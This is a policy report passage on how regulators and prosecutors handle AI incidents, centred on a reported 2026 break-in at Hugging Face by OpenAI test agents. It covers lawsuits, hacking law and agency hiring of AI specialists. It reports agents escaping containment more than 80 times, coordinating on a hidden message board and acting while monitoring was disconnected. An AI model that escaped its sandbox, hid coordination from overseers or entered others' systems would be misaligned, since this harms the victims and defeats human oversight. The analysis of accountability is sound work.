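METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had set the limits of their work, so OpenAI's own report gave the fuller story of the weeks before and the days after. The main public account of what OpenAI's staff knew before 9 July therefore comes from OpenAI, which could matter in court.

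Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, made a similar complaint in September. He wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also accused the company of leaving important details out of its own report. OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

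### California's leverage and its suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started from a stronger position than most other state attorneys general because OpenAI's 2025 restructuring had to pass a review by his office and by Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that the two used the review to press OpenAI's board about children's use of ChatGPT.

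Bonta's approval came with a binding agreement that required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Drecksler. A lawyer with no technical training can use this commitment to ask for the committee's minutes on the models that attacked Hugging Face, and a lack of minutes would also be evidence. Jennings has also served a subpoena on OpenAI, about a year after approving the restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

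The agreement's role is still hard to measure. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", which suggests that it could contact the company directly while other states relied on news reports. But press accounts of his lawsuit describe claims under consumer and nuisance law, with no claim that OpenAI broke the agreement. This leverage is also rare, since few developers will need an attorney general's permission to reorganise.

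California served its subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued 47 days later. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack, deceived the public about its safeguards and "thwarted" his investigation. He calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

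Accounts differ on how much OpenAI handed over. According to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, California says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. YAC News describes the response as a 14-page letter with no documents, perhaps because it is referring to one subpoena and Smalley to several.

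OpenAI says it has been transparent. Its spokesperson cited the technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing similar behaviour. The company also says it will keep sharing information with Bonta's office. In the statements reporters quote, it has not answered the accusation that it withheld records.

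California wants an injunction, repayment of losses and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state could instead ask the court to count misleading statements to users, which could make the total far higher. The injunction probably matters more than the penalties because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

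### More than 80 incidents against 27

California's complaint says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If the two numbers count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them.

The figures of 27 and 80 may cover different kinds of event. "Loss of control" could include an agent that left its sandbox and did nothing further, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition when it published the 27. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the 80 as escapes from containment, which is narrower than loss of control. Neither figure is a count of victims, since a single incident can affect many organisations or none. California needs a dated list describing each incident, and it accuses OpenAI of refusing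 to provide details of all the incidents OpenAI knows about.

Getting the total required no engineering expertise, because any lawyer can ask a company how often something has happened. But it did require an official who could ask in private and had legal powers in reserve. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the figure in response to a subpoena or in earlier talks, so legal compulsion may only partly explain the disclosure.

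Most of what the public knows about the break-in came out in other ways:

| What became known | Who made it known | How public agencies learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | Hugging Face, by 16 July | From the victim, which told the FBI |
| Whose agents they were | OpenAI, 21 July | From OpenAI's announcement |
| The notes and the disconnected monitoring | People who spoke to Reuters, 24 July | From the news |
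| The agents' secret message board | OpenAI, 5 August; METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | From a conference talk and a published report |
| Early warning signs and misplaced training rewards | OpenAI, 26 August | From a published report |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI, before the suit of 16 November | From OpenAI, during California's investigation |

Only the information in the last row came from an agency's own investigation. The complaint also says how many agents used the message board and how many joined the attack, but METR's investigators had published both figures in August. On this evidence, outside experts supplied much of the technical analysis, OpenAI supplied nearly all the raw material, and agencies have so far used their legal powers to obtain one important number, with a dispute about documents.

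This understates the effect of legal pressure. OpenAI published its report three weeks after fifteen attorneys general had threatened it with sanctions for losing evidence, which gave it a good reason to publish its own account first. It might also have published less if nobody could have forced it to disclose the rest later.

Now that Bonta has sued, his office can also require OpenAI to testify, so the most informative stage of the investigation may still be ahead.

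### What an engineer might have added

Alabama's subpoena offers a rare look at what an office requests when it investigates a developer, and many of its requests are good. It demands the names of everyone involved in the test and of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of testing. It also demands documents about any other intrusion by an OpenAI model, which would cover many of the 80 incidents if the company read the request fairly.

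The requests follow the news closely, though, and several quote OpenAI's blog post or Reuters word for word. None of the sixteen mentions training, which OpenAI named two days later as a possible cause, although a request for everything about the unreleased model would probably cover it. An engineer might have asked directly which behaviour had been rewarded in training, which monitoring alerts had fired and who had seen them.

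The delivery instructions also seem designed for emails and memos. Alabama asks for electronic documents as page images with searchable text, on a CD-ROM, DVD or hard drive, unless its office agrees otherwise. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board. An analyst would want these as data with exact times, to sort them and follow one agent from start to finish, which would be slow with page images.

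None of this proves that Alabama lacked technical advice. Lawyers often draft broadly on purpose and attach standard instructions to every subpoena. The office could also fix these problems with a phone call or a second demand, and the public record contains no sign that it lost evidence because of the problems.

California has been building its own AI unit, but its main complaint is that OpenAI refused to provide details, and engineers cannot analyse logs the state does not have. So far, lack of access has held the states back more than lack of expertise. That could change quickly if a judge orders OpenAI to produce everything, because the state would then have to make sense of it.

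### Why hacking law is a poor fit

A person who did what the agents did would probably face criminal charges. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 so that the law would not punish people who access someone else's files by mistake. Some offences under the Act cover reckless damage, but only when the access was intentional.

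Justice Department policy makes the requirement stricter in practice. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Hugging Face plainly had not authorised anyone to enter its servers, but nobody has shown that a person at OpenAI told the agents to enter them or knew that they had.

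Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." He also doubts that an amendment would solve the problem, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way whatever technology the offender uses.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession. The comparison is effective because a company can profit from an agent's work much as it profits from an employee's. But US law can hold a company responsible for an employee's crime partly because the employee had a guilty mind. Courts have not accepted that software has one, so replacing the words assumes the point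 in dispute.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, looks for the guilty mind among the people at the company. The first developer whose agents did this could say it had not known they could. After the second, third or fourth case, Kajunju argues, "we can't say that anymore". US courts support this argument somewhat, since they already treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a likely fact as if they knew it. But a developer may know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is currently inside Hugging Face's servers.

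On the public evidence, Bailey's view seems stronger for the July break-in. Kajunju's view becomes stronger with each new incident, and it makes the dates of the 80 losses of control more important than the total. If sixty of them happened before 9 July and managers had read the reports, a prosecutor could at least argue that the company had deliberately ignored the problem. That argument would be much weaker if OpenAI found most of them only when it searched its logs in August. Someone with technical training would have to establish those dates from the logs, so settling the legal question of intent can require technical expertise.

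State civil law avoids most of this problem. California's Unfair Competition Law does not require proof that a company intended harm. The nuisance claim is somewhat harder to prove because California courts have asked in earlier cases, such as one over lead paint, whether the company knew of the danger. That may be one reason Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew.

### What federal prosecutors have done

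By early December 2026, federal prosecutors had not publicly announced charges or a criminal investigation over the break-in. The FBI declined to comment for Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI says it communicated with law enforcement but has not said what about. Criminal investigations in the United States are often secret until someone is charged, so prosecutors may be doing more than they have announced.

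If prosecutors have decided against a case, other reasons are more likely than a lack of expertise. The Justice Department has had a specialist computer crime section for decades, and Bailey, who worked there, gives a legal objection to charging anyone. Hugging Face, the victim, might not help a prosecution much either. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The law does not require malice, but a defence lawyer could still quote that statement to a jury.

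The known federal activity is civil. Duball mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The commission enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and some experts Johnson interviewed think it could treat break-ins by agents as a violation. The commission would not have to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face, which is also the case under California's consumer law.

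### Florida's case about ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI before the break-in and needed much less inside information. Its 83-page complaint of June 2026 treats ChatGPT as a defective product and a public nuisance, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. The state says OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe although it gave minors dangerous content, helped people commit violence and made users dependent on it. The complaint also names Altman as a defendant, and the state's Attorney General alleges he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

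Much of the technical knowledge in this case came from outside the state government. Florida relies on warnings that it says OpenAI received from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder notes many documented cases of people harmed by ChatGPT and similar systems. An investigator can also open an account and see how the chatbot answers a child, but nobody outside OpenAI could test the agents that attacked Hugging Face this way.

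At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to Boone, so a state evidently does not need a team of engineers to bring such a case. Winning one may take more expertise. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and a court may have to decide whether they were adequate by the standards of the time. If so, Florida will need an expert who can compare them with what other developers were doing.

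ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues* (2026) reports that Florida's criminal inquiry concerns ChatGPT's possible role in a fatal 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The conversations would be fairly easy to read. Proving that a company is criminally responsible for what its chatbot told a killer would be harder, and more computer scientists would help only a little with that.

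### The Paris inquiry into X and Grok

French prosecutors had more technical help from the start. Their inquiry began in January 2025 with complaints about X's recommendation algorithm, including one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office said it was relying partly on contributions from French researchers and material from public institutions. The office has its own cybercrime section and could call on specialists in the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces.

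X refused to hand over its algorithm that summer, arguing that the experts who would study it were biased against the company. The French state had people willing to analyze the algorithm but could not get it. California says it has much the same problem with OpenAI.

When the inquiry widened to Grok, the chatbot built by xAI, investigators could see some of the evidence without access to the model, because Grok had posted its sexualised images on X. They would need access to the model or xAI's internal records to show which safeguards the company had left out and who made that decision.

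French prosecutors can also search an office, as they did in February 2026, and take documents the company did not select for them. But xAI's engineers and training records are mostly in the United States, so a search in Paris may miss the most useful records. The prosecutors would then have to ask for American help, and a skilled cybercrime section does little to speed that up.

### How to tell a lack of expertise from a lack of law

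Prosecutors rarely explain why they did not bring a case, so it is difficult to tell whether they lacked a suitable law or the ability to use one. The answer might be clear if the Justice Department published its reasons for declining to charge a developer. If prosecutors accepted a full account of what the agents did but concluded that nobody had intended the access, that would suggest that the law was the obstacle. Being unable to determine what the agents did would suggest that prosecutors lacked records or skills, and knowing whether they had the logs at the time would help show which.

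California's suit may provide better evidence because it will happen mostly in public. If a judge rules that nuisance law does not cover AI testing, the problem will be the law. If the state gets the logs but loses because its witnesses cannot explain why OpenAI's safeguards fell below a reasonable standard, the problem will be missing expertise. If the two sides spend years arguing over which documents OpenAI must produce, access will still be the main obstacle.

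Researchers could also compare states, since California, Delaware and Alabama have all subpoenaed OpenAI about the same incident. If an office with engineers spots gaps in OpenAI's answers months before the others, expertise is making a difference. The comparison would be rough because California is much larger than the other two states, and California and Delaware had both approved OpenAI's restructuring.

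A change in the law would be a stronger test. Congress could make a developer liable whenever its agents enter someone else's computers without permission, whatever its staff intended. If the same offices, with the same staff, then brought successful cases within a year or two, that would show the old law had been the problem. If they had the logs and the new law but still brought no cases, the argument for hiring engineers would be much stronger.

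## Can public agencies hire and keep AI specialists?

If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over its logs, California will need people who can read them. The state's attorney general has been trying to hire such people since at least the autumn of 2025. Other governments have tried too, with larger budgets or different kinds of organisation. A fair comparison would cover how many posts each government funded and filled, what it paid, how long people stayed and whether they worked on cases. Governments announce new posts but say much less about who took them and what those people did.

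### The price of California's AI programme

Consumer groups supported SB 69, which would have required an AI programme in the attorney general's office. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support 7.11.25* (2025), an agency that suspects an algorithm of discriminating has to understand how the algorithm works, what evidence to collect and how to prove the case. The letter argued that this often takes technologists, and that the bill would help pay for them.

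The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed the bill 14–0, and the Judiciary Committee passed it 12–0. The Appropriations Committee then looked at the cost. The state's Department of Justice, run by the attorney general, expected to spend $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. The money would pay for 28 posts and for outside consultants to advise and train the department's AI staff. The department said it could not run the programme without new funding.

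The full-year figure, including consultants, is $250,000 per post. The posts were spread across the consumer and criminal law divisions, the general counsel's office and administration, which means many of the 28 would have been lawyers or support staff. The estimate did not include a count of engineers.

Bloomberg Government's *California’s AI bills run up against cash-strapped state budget* (2025) warned in May that AI bills were likely to face cuts in August. LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025) records that the Appropriations Committee held SB 69 back on 29 August, and CARB's *Senate Bill 69 (McNerney, Jerry), Artificial Intelligence Program* (2025) lists the bill as dead. CARB, the state's air quality agency, was following the bill because it began as a measure on grants for cleaner cars. The committee puts expensive bills in a "suspense file" and decides on them together, usually without giving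 reasons. Cost is the most likely reason here, since nobody in the two earlier Assembly committees voted against the bill.

### The programme Bonta started anyway

Bonta went ahead without the bill. By November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to a law firm's note to clients, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 he told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The article gave no staff numbers.

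State budget papers are the best indication of the programme's size. For the year starting in July 2026, the governor proposed twelve new posts in the Department of Justice to enforce two AI laws. Eight were for SB 53, the law on frontier developers, and four were for AB 853, which requires companies to help people tell when AI has made or altered an image, video or recording. The twelve posts would cost about $3.4 million in the first year.

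The department has 6,093 posts, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), so the twelve would make up about 0.2% of its workforce. This number is only a rough guide to the programme's size. The budget papers do not link the twelve posts to the programme, and staff in both houses recommended leaving the requests undecided that spring. The office may have received fewer posts or moved existing employees into the programme. Some of the new hires would also have other duties under SB 53, such as reviewing whistleblowers' complaints and writing an annual report.

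The department said it needed help because it lacked the legal and technical resources to assess companies' AI labels, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale that AB 853 requires (California Assembly Budget Committee, 2026). This is stronger evidence of a capacity gap than a campaign group's letter, although a department asking for money has a reason to stress what it lacks.

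Other state agencies need people to carry out the same laws. The governor proposed two posts at the Office of Emergency Services to set up the system that receives developers' incident reports. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) shows that the final budget gave the Department of Technology one post and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants for its part of SB 53. Spreading a few specialists across three agencies makes it harder for them to learn from one another, and an engineer working alone has nobody to check her work.

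A funded post can still stay vacant. The same budget set aside $1.35 million for a contract with two university programmes, which will study vacancies among the state's workplace safety inspectors and design a way to recruit and train more. Workplace inspection is a much older profession than AI investigation, so the attorney general may well have trouble filling the AI posts too.

### What $250,000 pays for

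California does not seem to have budgeted any extra money to attract AI specialists. In May 2026 the Department of Justice asked for $4.1 million to hire 16 people for antitrust cases, Eichelberger (2026) reported. That is about $256,000 each, slightly more than the estimate for SB 69. The department's other requests were similar:

| Purpose | Posts | Yearly cost | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
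| AI programme under SB 69 (never funded) | 28 | $7.0 million | $250,000 |
| Frontier AI law, SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,500 |
| AI labelling law, AB 853 | 4 | $1.2 million | $302,500 |
| Antitrust cases | 16 | $4.1 million | $256,000 |
| Law on pharmacy benefit managers | 3 | $0.9 million | $294,000 |

The pharmacy request was for two lawyers and a legal secretary. The AI posts cost about the same, which suggests that the department mostly planned to hire lawyers, or engineers on lawyers' salaries. These sums also have to cover benefits, office costs and, for some of the laws, consultants. OpenAI's lowest-paid research scientists earn almost as much in salary alone.

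The department plans to hire consultants for some of the deeper technical knowledge, and expected to spend $250,000 on them for investigations under SB 53. For another law, on social media warning labels, it expected computer science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. That might be enough to prepare an expert for trial, but it would cover only a small part of the work of examining everything that OpenAI's agents left on their message board.

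A full-time employee would work about 1,800 hours for the same money. Consultants therefore make sense for a narrow, one-time question but not for months of reading logs.

In principle, penalties from AI cases could pay for the specialists who work on them. The proposed AB 853 posts would be paid for from California's Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from consumer cases and can be used to fund new cases. But the state borrowed $280 million from the fund over two years for its general budget. The Senate committee's agenda projects that the fund's balance will fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in mid-2027. The state is due to repay the loans from around 2027–28, but no repayment date is binding. A large penalty against OpenAI would also refill the fund, but probably years after the office needed the engineers.

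It is harder to tell whether California's specialists have worked on real cases, because prosecutors seldom say who did the technical work. In January 2026 the office quickly sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop generating sexualised images of people without their consent. Those images were public, so the quick response shows little about technical skill. The suit against OpenAI is a better test. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) complains of inadequate monitoring, so someone will have to explain to the court what adequate monitoring would have looked like. If that person works for Bonta, the programme will have provided expertise that lawyers could not.

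### How Britain recruited from the developers

The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest evidence that a government can recruit AI specialists. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist, and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming its chief technology officer.

The UK AI Security Institute gets around civil service pay limits by splitting its technical salaries in two. According to its *Careers* page, technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance" that they can spend as they like. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 in total. At the top level, £68,770 was base salary and the rest was the allowance. The government also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £20,000 a year at that level.

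This is far less than a developer would pay. The institute partly makes up for this with benefits that are hard to get elsewhere in government, including early access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and permission to publish. Staff can also pursue long-term research without turning it into a product. An ordinary police force could copy the allowance, but it could not offer early access to models, and much of its work would have to stay secret until trial.

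Hiring procedures also affect who an agency can recruit. The institute tests applicants for technical roles with interviews and coding exercises, and does not require the rigid answer formats common in civil service recruitment. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these roles and sponsor their visas. However, some posts require security checks, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. An engineer who moved from San Francisco could start testing models fairly soon but might have to wait years to see sensitive intelligence about criminal groups.

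The institute's careers page quotes two senior scientists, Irving and former research director Yarin Gal, on why it is a good place to work, but says that both have left those posts. An organisation with more than 100 specialists can survive such departures, but a state office with four might lose the only person who understood a case. In November 2026 the institute was advertising no technical vacancies, perhaps because its team was full or because it had paused hiring.

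### Whether the institute's knowledge reaches detectives

The government announced the criminal misuse team, the institute's closest link to policing, in February 2025. That July the institute was still advertising for a research engineer and someone to lead its work on criminal misuse, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. Even an organisation with good pay and a strong reputation can take months to staff a small team.

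The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how the team works out which stages of a crime AI could make easier, then measures how much current models help. Specialists in particular crimes pose as offenders and try to get a model to assist them. The team also planned to test consumer apps, such as photo editors, that are built on larger models. These tests could help police enforce Britain's new ban on tools that make intimate images without consent.

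The team also analyses usage data to see how people misuse AI and get around safeguards. This work would be less useful to a detective because the data are anonymised and come from open sources. A detective might learn about a new method of fraud from them, but not who is using it.

A prosecutor could still use the institute's published research, even if the researchers never spoke to a detective. If the institute published a test showing that a common safeguard fails against a simple trick, a developer that relied on the same safeguard a year later would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

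Unpublished results are more difficult because developers may insist on confidentiality when they let the institute see a model early. If a scientist found that an unreleased model would help with blackmail, and the police later investigated a blackmail case involving it, she might know which tests to ask for but be unable to say so. The institute's agreements with developers should therefore state what happens when a court or prosecutor wants the findings. A developer might refuse to accept such a term, and the government would then have to decide whether early access was worth keeping the findings confidential.

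Personal contact would help with less sensitive questions. A detective with a strange chatbot log needs half an hour with someone who has seen a hundred of them more than she needs a research paper. The institute's scientists already learn about offenders from serious crime experts elsewhere in government. To help detectives learn from the scientists in turn, the government could place a few of them with the National Crime Agency for six months at a time, or give detectives a named person to call.

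### The EU's AI Office

When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. That is more than the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research have combined. But the office also promotes AI use in Europe, supports research and coordinates policy, so only some of its staff examine the most capable models. Nearly everyone at a small evaluator works on testing or supports those who do.

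The office has hired many of its specialists as contract agents, who are temporary staff paid under EU rules. It can also borrow officials from national governments. It contracts out particular technical tasks, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks from advanced models. This mixture is sensible, but the private evaluators that might bid for such work recruit from the same few hundred people as the office does.

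Occasional outside help may not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that checking a system from time to time, as regulators usually do, does not equip them to supervise AI agents. One of their examples is an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that ran a small vending business. After Anthropic improved the model and the way it supervised the agent, the business did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

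An evaluator who had visited only Anthropic's offices might have concluded that the agent was ready for work. To catch a difference like this, a regulator has to watch agents in several places over a long period, which takes permanent staff. Prosecutors can manage with temporary help more often than the AI Office can, because they usually have to establish what an agent did in one place on certain dates.

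### The FBI and the federal government's hiring drives

In December 2024 the US Justice Department's inspector general published an audit that found the FBI's efforts to adopt AI were at an early stage. The obstacles included difficulty recruiting and keeping AI specialists, tight budgets, old computer systems and too little information from vendors about the AI in their products. The audit covered the FBI's own use of AI, not its ability to investigate developers. But an agency that struggles to hire people to run its own AI will probably also struggle to spare specialists to examine a developer's.

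The audit is out of date because the federal government has since cut its workforce heavily and more capable AI tools have changed what a small team can do. The break-in at Hugging Face gave the FBI an early chance to use whatever expertise it now has, but the bureau has not said publicly who examined the evidence.

The wider federal record suggests that agencies can succeed in hiring AI specialists without gaining much lasting expertise. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a "talent surge" to bring AI specialists into government, and by the following summer agencies had hired more than 200. The Justice Department appointed Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton computer scientist and lawyer, as its first chief AI officer. This was quick by government standards, and it is good evidence that some people with the right skills will accept public pay.

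In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing federal employees on probation, a status that normally covers the first year or two in a job. These employees are the easiest to dismiss because they have fewer protections than established staff, so an agency that had just recruited its AI specialists risked losing them first. A few weeks later the government closed 18F, a team of technologists that had helped agencies build and buy software for about a decade.

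By December 2025 the government was hiring technologists again. The US Tech Force, announced that month, aimed to recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The pay is respectable, but a suit against a developer can easily last longer than two years, so a recruit who helped draft the first subpoena might leave before the trial. A prosecutor's office would do better to offer a term that runs until the case ends.

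The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, went through similar changes. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Paul Christiano, who had led AI alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and that June the government renamed the body and gave it a new mission. It continued testing and in September 2025 published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

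The centre kept some expertise through a change of government, although it had started with a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. Like the British institute, it has no power to prosecute. It also sits in a different department from US attorneys, and would have to weigh any request from them for help against its need to stay on good terms with the developers that show it their models.

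### Specialists who work for the police

Singapore put its technologists much closer to the people they serve. The Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) opened in December 2019 with about 1,300 staff. It belongs to the Ministry of Home Affairs, which also runs the police, prisons, immigration control and civil defence. HTX develops technology for all of them and places some of its engineers and scientists inside these services, so a police officer with a technical problem may be able to get help from someone in the same building.

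The agency's size also helps it keep people. An engineer can move from drones to digital forensics, or become a manager, without leaving public service. In a local police force she might be the only engineer and have no senior technical job to move up to. HTX employs specialists in many fields, though, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many could analyze a frontier model in depth.

The Netherlands chose a smaller and cheaper model, the National Police Lab AI, which started in 2019 as a partnership between the Dutch police and universities including Utrecht and Amsterdam. Doctoral students with academic supervisors work on problems the police bring them. One project deals with online shopping fraud, which people report to the Dutch police tens of thousands of times a year. The person reporting enters what happened into a program, which identifies missing facts and assesses whether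 the case looks like fraud under Dutch law. The program can also show the reasons for its assessment, which matters if the person disagrees.

The Dutch lab does not have to match industry pay, because it offers students a doctorate, real data and a problem they can publish on. Turnover is high by design, since students leave when they finish, but some may join the police, and the supervisors stay and keep much of the knowledge. An attorney general near a large university could set up a similar lab for the cost of a few staff positions. The students could not work on live cases as freely as employees, because a thesis is public and the evidence is usually confidential.

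Both organisations mainly build tools for the police, and neither was set up to investigate a frontier developer, so they are better evidence that agencies can recruit specialists than that they can prosecute developers. HTX, the Dutch lab and Britain's institute differ in almost every other way, but each gives its specialists technical colleagues and work they would find hard to get in a company. Their funding has also been steady enough for people to plan a few years ahead. Generous pay helped in Britain, but the Dutch lab has hired and kept specialists without it.

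California's plan lacks some of these advantages. Its twelve posts are divided between two laws and include lawyers, which may leave only three or four engineers. The main attraction of these jobs would be the chance to read a frontier developer's internal records that nobody outside the company has seen. Some researchers would take a large pay cut for that, provided the state wins access to the records.

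### Borrowing people and managing their conflicts of interest

An agency that cannot hire a specialist may be able to borrow one through a secondment, in which someone works for the agency for a fixed time and then returns to her old employer. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies. These assignments can last up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The original employer can keep paying part or all of the salary, so a professor need not lose income or her position.

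Leaving companies out is sensible in this field. An engineer on loan from a developer would know more about current systems than almost any professor, but she would expect to go back. People would have trouble trusting the result if she helped investigate her own employer. If she investigated a competitor, she would return to her employer knowing the competitor's secrets. She could still teach prosecutors how training runs and logs work in general, as long as she stayed away from open cases.

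People who leave developers for good pose a milder form of the same problem. California law generally bars public officials from taking part in decisions that affect a company if they have invested $2,000 or more in it, or if it has paid them $500 or more in the previous twelve months. An engineer who left OpenAI in March would usually have to stay out of the OpenAI case until the following March, and for longer if she still held shares. She could work on a case against another developer in the meantime, unless it would noticeably affect the value of her shares.

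These rules can leave a small unit short of staff. If two of its four engineers came from OpenAI within the last year, half the team could not work on the state's most important AI case if it involved OpenAI. Hiring from several companies and from universities would reduce the risk. Recruiting early would also help, since a specialist who joins a year before the next big incident will be free to work on it.

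Some potential recruits have left developers after a dispute, like the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. They may care more about the work than the salary, and they would know which records to ask for. But they would still owe their former employer confidentiality, and if they testified against it, its lawyers would tell the jury they held a grudge. An agency could have them testify about what they saw and ask someone else to give the expert opinion.

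Conflicts of interest from owning shares are the easiest to remove. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that grew into Britain's AI Security Institute, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. A new employee might have to sell at a bad time, or might struggle to sell at all if the company is private. US federal law lets many officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell investments to avoid a conflict, and states could offer a similar deferral.

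Governments also have conflicts of interest. The British government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both its criminal misuse team and a new agreement with Anthropic. A separate unit for "sovereign AI" made the agreement, which was meant to find uses for AI in public services and help the economy grow. The ministry responsible for the institute therefore also wants developers to invest in Britain. Nothing suggests that this has influenced the team's research. But a scientist who found that Anthropic's model was unusually helpful to fraudsters would be criticizing one of her ministry's partners, and she would need to be able to publish the finding or take it to the police without a minister's permission.

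The last conflict arises when specialists leave for industry. US federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on personally and substantially. It does not stop an engineer from joining the developer she investigated and working on something else. A broader ban would protect cases better, but it would also put off good applicants, who know that public jobs in this field may not last. An agency could instead pay departing specialists to wait six months or a year before joining industry. For an engineer on $200,000, that would cost between $100,000 and $200,000, much less than the cost of a case that collapses because the state's expert was negotiating a job with the defendant.

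## Does training police and prosecutors close the gap?

An agency that cannot hire enough specialists can train its existing staff in AI. Training costs much less than recruitment and reaches far more people. But police now mostly learn how to use AI in their own work, which does little to prepare them for a case against a developer.

### What the courses cover

In August 2026 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, released an online course on Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant available to forces through a national contract. Its motto is "Use. Check. Own.", according to the College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). Officers may use Copilot to help with administrative work, but they must check what it produces and remain responsible for the result. They need specific approval to use it to write or edit evidence. The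 course takes about ten minutes, which is enough time to explain these rules but too little to teach anyone how to measure a tool's error rate.

The College of Policing expects more of the people who run AI projects. Its *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) advises them on how to choose, test and introduce a tool. The National Police Chiefs' Council has also asked every force to name an AI lead, ideally someone with experience of digital projects, according to the College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025). Someone with that experience may still not know how to test a language model. The College's *Appendix 2*, a list of suggested roles, suggests that a member of the project team lead the testing "unless bringing in external expertise", so a force that lacks the skill has to find an expert elsewhere.

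INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime research institute, publish a similar toolkit for police worldwide. It is a set of documents rather than a course. It includes principles, a workbook and questionnaires that help a force assess its readiness and the risks of a system. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) criticises the toolkit for treating general-purpose AI as "a minor variation on a familiar theme".

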